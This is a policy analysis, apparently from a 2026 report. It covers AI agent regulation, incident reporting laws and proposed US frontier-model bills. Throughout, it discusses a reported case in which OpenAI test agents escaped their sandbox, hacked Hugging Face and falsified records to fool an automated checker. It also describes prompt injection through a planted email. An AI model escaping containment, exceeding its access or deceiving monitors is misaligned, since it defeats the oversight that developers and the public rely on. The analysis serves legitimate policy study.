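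Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already regulates, or because its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. These include employment, education, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that pays household bills would not, even if both ran on the same model and had the same access to email.

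Most general-purpose agents appear to fall outside the high-risk class because their suppliers do not intend them for a listed use, but draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 could bring some of them into it. The draft would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, an office agent could still be high-risk if its supplier advertised it as able to handle "any task in your human resources department" but prohibited hiring decisions in the small print.

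A deployer can also make an agent high-risk by giving it a new purpose. If an employer adapts a general office agent to screen job applicants, the Act treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then help with documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk uses. Suppliers therefore have reason to rule this out, which could leave an employer with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

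The duties on high-risk systems cover several of the six controls.

| Control | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it |
| Logs | The system must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
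| Robustness and security | The system must cope with errors and resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses |
| Identity and least access | The Act has no express duty for either, though a provider may need both to make an agent secure |

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's duties suit agents poorly. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which presupposes that an outside judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. This requirement works for a system that identifies images but is much harder to apply to their example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local policy may favor different decisions. They think robustness comes closer to what people want from an agent, although suppliers still struggle to achieve it.

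They make a similar objection to human oversight, since companies buy agents to work largely without people. The Act requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risk, autonomy and context, which leaves some room for adjustment. A housing office could let an agent collect documents and arrange appointments by itself but have an official decide every refusal. This would serve the duty's purpose only if the official had time to read the file and felt free to disagree.

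None of these duties applies yet. Under a June 2026 amendment, those on systems in the eight listed areas start on 2 December 2027, and those on regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that would spell them out were late. Without those standards, companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" robustness meant. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties. The delay lets European employers use agents to rank applicants for another year without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

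The duties would probably not have covered Binance's AI tool, which helped developers inside the company and does not obviously fit any of the listed areas. The Act's risk classes depend mainly on the decisions a system makes about people and the products it controls. The Act can therefore impose fewer duties for an agent with access to billions of dollars than for one that sorts applications for a part-time job.

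### China and other countries

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They can cover agents offered to consumers. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If a provider finds that a customer is using the service for illegal activity, it must warn the customer or restrict or end their access. It must also keep records and report the matter.

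These duties address misuse more directly than the EU's high-risk rules, because they require the provider to act against the customer. But the measures mainly regulate content and don't specify what access an agent may have or which of its actions need human approval. They also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company's internal agent could fall outside them, much as Binance's tool probably falls outside the EU's high-risk class.

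Many countries have done little to restrict agents' permissions. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed public information from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, restricting permissions and controlling how organisations deploy advanced AI. Most were better prepared institutionally than in technical testing or compliance checking. The assessment covers published arrangements, not how securely companies run their agents, so companies in a country with few rules could still deploy agents carefully.

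## Reporting incidents to government

A reporting duty requires a company to tell a government agency when something goes wrong with its AI. The report comes too late to prevent that incident, but the agency can use it to warn other companies, and legislators can learn from it which risks are real. California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. All three laws define an incident so narrowly that they probably don't cover the attack on Hugging Face.

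### What reports are for

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that compulsory reporting helps narrow the gap between what developers and governments know, and that evidence from real incidents can resolve disputes about how dangerous the technology is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observes that without such reports, nobody in government can tell how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

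Reports can also lead other companies to look for the same fault. Anthropic found its own intrusions only after OpenAI's public admission in July prompted it to look. If OpenAI had reported its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May to an agency that could alert other developers, Anthropic might have started looking almost two months earlier.

Aviation has long relied on incident reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points to the European Union's system, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and avoids punishing people for reporting. The paper takes this system as proof that regulators can require reports and still treat the people who make them leniently. The comparison with AI has limits, because a pilot who reports a faulty instrument has a personal interest in getting it fixed, whereas an AI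 developer reports on its own product, sometimes while trying to raise money.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that builds an equally capable model with less computing power has no duty to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

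- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

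A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The Binance theft was more than six times the property threshold, but it would probably not qualify because human attackers directed it.

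A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

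If a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue fails to report an incident, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to.

Cal OES must review the reports that developers submit. It may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but Cal OES must produce an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand further evidence or halt a test.

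Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives the state some information about unreleased models even when no reportable incident has occurred. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty tied to risk assessments can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard for them, because a company can reduce what it has to report by doing less assessment.

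### Why the intrusion "did not meet the threshold"

At a hearing in the California Assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That ruled out the first three kinds of incident, so only the fourth, concerning deception, could apply.

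SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably meets this part of the definition. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

They were less sure in July that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigators strengthened the case in August by showing that agents had falsified some of their records, though the falsifications were aimed mainly at an automated checker rather than OpenAI's staff.

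The remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or destruction the law describes. The wording also allows a broader reading, under which hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a company could be evidence of that risk.

The deadline makes the problem worse. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, three weeks before the investigators published their findings. OpenAI would have had to judge whether its agents had been deceptive, and how much catastrophic risk they demonstrated, before much of the evidence was available. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law shouldn't require a company to have such evidence before reporting, because reports are supposed to produce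 it.

Cal OES defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED he still considered it strong but unfinished. He also believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

OpenAI did tell law enforcement and other authorities about the intrusion, according to a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg cited by KQED. A Reuters investigation, described by Mission Local, linked the company to the hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May, which it had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that case either. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. An absence of reports could mean that no qualifying incidents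 had occurred or that companies had failed to report them.

### New York, Illinois and other reporting rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) defines an incident in nearly the same way as SB 53 but gives developers much less time to report one. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by postponing a formal decision. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules requiring further information after an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

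Illinois also requires reports within 72 hours, sent to its emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates the signing to 6 July 2026, in the week before agents broke into Hugging Face. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. The law firm considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Arnold and Llerena found that all three define a critical safety incident identically, so they also share the same gap.

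The table applies these laws and the main European and federal rules to the July intrusion.

| Rule and status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Result for the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or deception showing materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No report required, according to the state |
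| New York, RAISE Act: in force from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not yet in force, and probably no report under its definition |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act: takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | The same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases | Not yet in force, and probably no report under its definition |
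| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: reporting article applies from August 2026, but the main requirements are postponed | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; less for deaths and critical infrastructure | No, because the test did not involve a high-risk system on the market |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models: voluntary, but supports binding duties in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguably yes for GPT-5.6 Sol; doubtful for the unreleased prototype |
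| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | An actively exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Warning within 24 hours; fuller notice within 72 hours | Not yet in force; now the duty could fall on makers of the flawed software |
| US critical-infrastructure law of 2022: implementing rule still unfinished in June 2026 | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | No, because the duty had not taken effect |
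| US securities rules: in force since 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | No, because neither company was listed |

The European code comes closest to covering the intrusion. OpenAI has signed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. With a five-day deadline starting on 20 July, the company would have had until 25 July to report to the EU's AI Office. It is less clear whether the code covers the prototype that powered most of the agents, because the underlying duties apply to models on the European market. A developer might therefore have to report the part of an attack that involved its released model but not the larger part that involved an unreleased one.

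The Cyber Resilience Act deals with flawed products. Its definition of an exploited flaw refers to a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether an agent cheating on a test counts as one. The securities rules protect investors, so even a listed company could stay silent about an attack that badly hurt a small victim but barely affected the company's finances.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to be able to shut their models down. If Congress creates a federal reporting system, companies may not have to file every report with both state and federal governments. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards.

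The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, compares the three state laws and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This support is notable because the think tank generally favours free markets. The argument is strongest for laws that produce information, and a definition that excludes the year's best-known AI incident produces very little information.

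### Why agents are hard to report on

The state laws mainly cover what a frontier model does to its developer or to large numbers of people, and do little to address attackers who hijack agents in ordinary use. Pustozerova and colleagues' September 2026 paper is about these attacks. Its two lead authors drew on advice from 23 experts in universities and industry to work out what a report on a hijacked agent should contain. They found no existing reporting standard for such incidents.

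With a conventional AI system, an investigator may need only the input and the faulty output. An agent takes many steps, and the cause of a failure may be in any of them or in how they combine. Suppose the household assistant has paid a false electricity invoice. A useful report would include the email with the planted instruction, the assistant's reasoning, and any changes to its memory. It would also show which tools the assistant used, whose credentials it paid with, and whether the owner had to approve the payment.

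Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both what an agent was able to do and what it did. An assistant may have permission to delete mail but never use it. Its designers may have intended a human to approve each payment, while in practice nobody did. In systems with several agents, the record should also trace who delegated each task, because every component may work as designed and still contribute to a harmful result.

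Someone has to collect this evidence before anything goes wrong, because planted text may disappear from an agent's working context after the task ends. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually and nobody notices until later. The paper leaves open how much companies should keep, given the cost and privacy risks, and which parts of a report should be compulsory.

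Better records would not help if the law did not require a report. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems applies only when an incident causes harm. A company that discovered attackers had taken control of its agent, and stopped them before they caused harm, would not have to report it. SB 53 has the same limitation, except for its narrow provision on deception.

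### Near misses and the number of reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The July case shows why requiring reports of near misses could matter. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. With a 72-hour deadline, a report of that event would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut them out. After an early report, an agency could have asked why OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July, though the report alone would not have stopped the attack.

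Those who would limit reports to actual harm have practical reasons. Companies can tell when someone has died, but they may disagree about whether an agent's odd behaviour could have become dangerous. A developer with good monitoring will also find more near misses than a careless one, so reporting them may make it look worse. And if developers had to report every time an agent tested the limits of its environment, the government could miss important cases among thousands of trivial ones.

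The number of reports depends on which incidents the law covers and who must report them. If a dozen developers each reported 80 losses of control, roughly the number in California's complaint against OpenAI, a small agency could read them all. It could not read a report on every blocked attempt by tens of thousands of agents, or on every suspicious email received by millions of household assistants. A workable rule might cover only cases where an agent gets past a control meant to contain it, and might apply only to developers at first.

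Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report an event when it is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposes a safety or security failure. They want regulators to be able to change this list, since some events will become less informative once they are well understood. They would let companies report less urgent events periodically, and they suggest a brief first notice when a full report would interfere with the response. They thought cases like the Hugging Face intrusion might allow a relaxed timetable. The warnings that emerged later weaken that suggestion, because a quarterly report on the events of 5 July could have arrived months too late.

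Sorting the reports takes expertise as well as time. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), said that California's choice of how to triage incident information will help shape its approach for years. The study describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and the government verifying their claims. It calls the law a critical first step but says California must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Verification would be difficult with the reports SB 53 now requires, because the short description need not explain how secure the test environment was, whether there had been earlier warnings, or how quickly the company told the victim.

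### Self-incrimination and reports that help attackers

A candid report may give regulators and plaintiffs evidence to sue the company that wrote it. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so a legislature can compel them to report. The legislature still has to consider whether fear of a lawsuit will lead companies to define incidents narrowly or avoid investigating them. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records but does not bar the state from using them against the company.

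The federal law on critical infrastructure offers more protection. Once in effect, it will generally prevent governments from bringing enforcement action based on information they obtained solely through a company's report, though they could still act on evidence from other sources. Similar protection might encourage AI developers to report near misses early, but it would be harder to justify for a company that ignored repeated warnings before its agents harmed somebody. A legislature could limit the protection to prompt and complete reports.

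Voluntary disclosure already carries some of these risks because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage, provided the state could detect those that failed to do so. SB 53 helps with detection by barring frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the authorities. The law also defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly for employees, to include tampering with a model's weights that damages property but injures nobody.

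Reports can also help attackers. Anyone who stole a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw from the agency could use it to exploit that flaw. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how someone could attack a company to force confidential information into the resulting report. Attackers who know the reporting rules might also design attacks that leave no trace in the required records, or submit false reports to work out a competitor's details from published totals. If a company uses an agent to write its reports, an attacker could hijack that agent.

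Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that companies separate the evidence they keep from what they disclose, and that reports that might become public use standard categories instead of narrative descriptions. Arnold and Llerena want investigators to have much more detail and agencies to share what they learn with those who can act on it. The two positions are compatible if full records stay confidential and other companies receive only what they need to protect themselves, such as the name of a flawed program and how to repair it. The agency that shares this information must be able to keep secrets, and a state emergency office may be less prepared for that than a national security agency.

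### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law, which it supported only after Newsom signed it.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

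The proposal would cover models before release and incidents in which no one dies, which addresses two of the law's main weaknesses. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly fit OpenAI's definition. The agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service on 5 July probably would not, because the service belonged to OpenAI rather than a third party. The proposal also focuses on monitoring, so a company could detect an incident without telling anyone unless the legislature also widened the reporting duty.

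OpenAI had commercial reasons to make the request. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he adds that the safeguards may be needed anyway. The request also fits a wider strategy that OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Under its June framework, Congress would write the state laws' protections into federal law and then pre-empt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Stronger wording in California, including any gaps in it, could therefore become the model for the whole country.

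OpenAI made its request with only days left in California's legislative session. When the next session opened on 7 December, lawmakers introduced bills that go well beyond reporting. Cal OES now receives incident reports on a four-part form. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that one of the bills, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would let the office order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

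## Testing, approval and shutdown requirements for frontier developers

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let the federal government test frontier models or stop dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026. A check required only at a model's release would have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, because most of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

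### How pre-release approval would work

Most countries require a regulator's approval before a company can sell a new medicine. A similar law for AI would have to specify which models it covers, who tests them, what counts as failing, who can stop a release and how a company can appeal.

The FRONTIER Act covers most of these points in detail, although it relies on regular assessments and emergency orders instead of requiring approval for every release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the details below come from the July version.

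According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 53. A developer's duties increase with its size, and only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by an outside verifier. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

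The largest developers would have to hire a private verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time. A verifier has reason to please the company that hires it, so the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

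Government staff could do the testing instead. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. It also warns that the testing agency's capacity limits how well a release check can work. If an agency could examine two models a month and developers finished four, half the models would have to wait or the testers would have to do less work on each. FRONTIER's new Commerce office could face the same problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's many tasks, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

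Under FRONTIER, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 million. The model could easily pass if it were likely to bring its users billions of dollars in benefits, even when the people exposed to the danger received none of them. A law could instead fail any model with a specified ability, such as escaping from a standard test environment. That rule would be easier to apply, but it might block a useful model whose safeguards controlled that ability.

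A poor assessment would not stop a release by itself. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix the problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, first with a provisional order that expires after 45 days and then with a final order that expires after 90. Renewing the final order would require a new finding of danger. A company that disobeyed could be penalized up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

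The company could appeal by requesting an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and, after that, in the appeals court.

The choice between emergency orders and required approval matters most when officials are slow or unsure. A company can release its model under an emergency-order system unless the Secretary acts, while required approval keeps the model off the market until the government is satisfied.

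### Models that never reach a release check

Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence for this view. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

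A rule that applies only to released models could encourage companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. Staff could use such a model to write code and help train the next one, possibly with fewer safeguards than a released version would have.

Internal use is harder to regulate because it has no clear starting point. Developers run a model many times during training, so requiring approval for each run would halt their work. A narrower rule could take effect when a developer first gives a model tools and network access, or when the developer switches off safeguards for a hacking test. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to address containment.

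Government testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Testers have to let a model try to hack to find out how well it can, often with some safeguards off. Agents took unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test. A law that gave government evaluators access to dangerous models should therefore hold the evaluators to the same containment rules as developers.

FRONTIER's emergency orders could apply to internal use and even to training, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the July attack. To issue one when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, the Commerce Secretary would have needed information from inside the company showing that agents had taken over an internal service, as well as grounds to expect dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage.

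### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would have the government test models itself. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead have stopped states from placing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting requirements on frontier developers.

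The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would give the main role to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI's admission, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Its thresholds and penalties appear in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

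| Proposal | Coverage | Regulator | Power to block | Internal use | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger developers | New Commerce office | Temporary emergency orders | Emergency orders can cover it | Safety frameworks due a year after enactment |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | New Commerce regulator | No release without approval | Approval applies at release | After enactment |
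| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models | New Commerce regulator, with powers for CAISI | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government evaluators test models before internal deployment | Emergency powers almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Generally, systems developed with over $100 million of computing, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Homeland Security | Orders to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Unclear for a model that earns no revenue | After enactment |

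Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require government approval, but independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. The quality of the approval decision would therefore depend on how well the government could check the verifiers' work.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. A model would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test it before the company used it internally or released it. CAISI could also require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. Such a rule addresses a danger that a release check cannot, because a company could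 develop several generations of models internally before releasing one.

SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028. The sponsors' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Secretary could use that authority to fill part of the gap, but would have less information to act on until regular testing began.

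Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. FRONTIER would let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Anthropic's approach would better protect companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but a dangerous model could keep running while the court considered the case. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

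In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, senators blocked a bill that would have made government review mandatory. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

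### Powers governments already use

The executive branch has already influenced releases without a new statute. President Trump's early-access scheme is voluntary, but developers may find it hard to refuse a request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

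That same day, agents in OpenAI's tests got back onto the internet. Three days later the agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows how a government can review a release while knowing little about how the developer uses the same model internally. It doesn't mean that officials were wrong to clear the model, because OpenAI had switched off its customer safeguards for the tests.

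In August, a group of senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that rigorous, predictable evaluation "requires a statutory framework". Companies also have reason to want one, because when approval depends on informal requests, a developer can't tell in advance what would satisfy the government or how to challenge a delay.

Export controls are a more forceful tool for the Commerce Department. They let it require a licence before a company sends certain software or technology abroad, or shares certain technology with foreign nationals in the United States. Lieu said the department had used this power to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

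Export controls can keep a powerful model away from foreign governments and criminals, but they are poorly suited to dealing with misaligned actions because they govern who receives a technology, not whether it is safe to run. An American developer whose agents broke out of a test on its own computers might not have exported anything. Companies also have limited rights to challenge export control decisions, because Congress exempted most of them from the usual court review of agency actions. FRONTIER's July text would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would then have a clear way to appeal, but the Commerce Department could be less free to use export controls for that purpose.

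The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in FRONTIER and SB 53. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

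These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

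The EU duties apply earlier than a release check because a developer must manage risks while it builds a model for the European market. They probably don't cover a research prototype that the developer never intends to sell there. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The law can require these frameworks to cover internal use, but someone has to check that companies follow them.

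### Evaluators inside companies and compulsory disclosure

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, has proposed placing evaluators inside companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Schiff (2026) calls independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and wants the law to require them at all companies. SAFE would use government employees for this work.

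An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, read its logs and see alerts as they arrive. Such an evaluator at OpenAI might have connected the message board that on-call staff found on 27 June with the takeover of an internal service on 5 July. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood arrived only after the attack.

Besides access, evaluators at an AI company would need the authority to escalate a warning and someone outside the company with the power to act on it. Large American banks have long had government examiners working on their premises, but supervision can still fall short. Federal Reserve supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators would also need safeguards against growing too close to the staff they work beside, such as rotating between companies. Because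 they would know some of the industry's most valuable secrets, they could become targets for spies.

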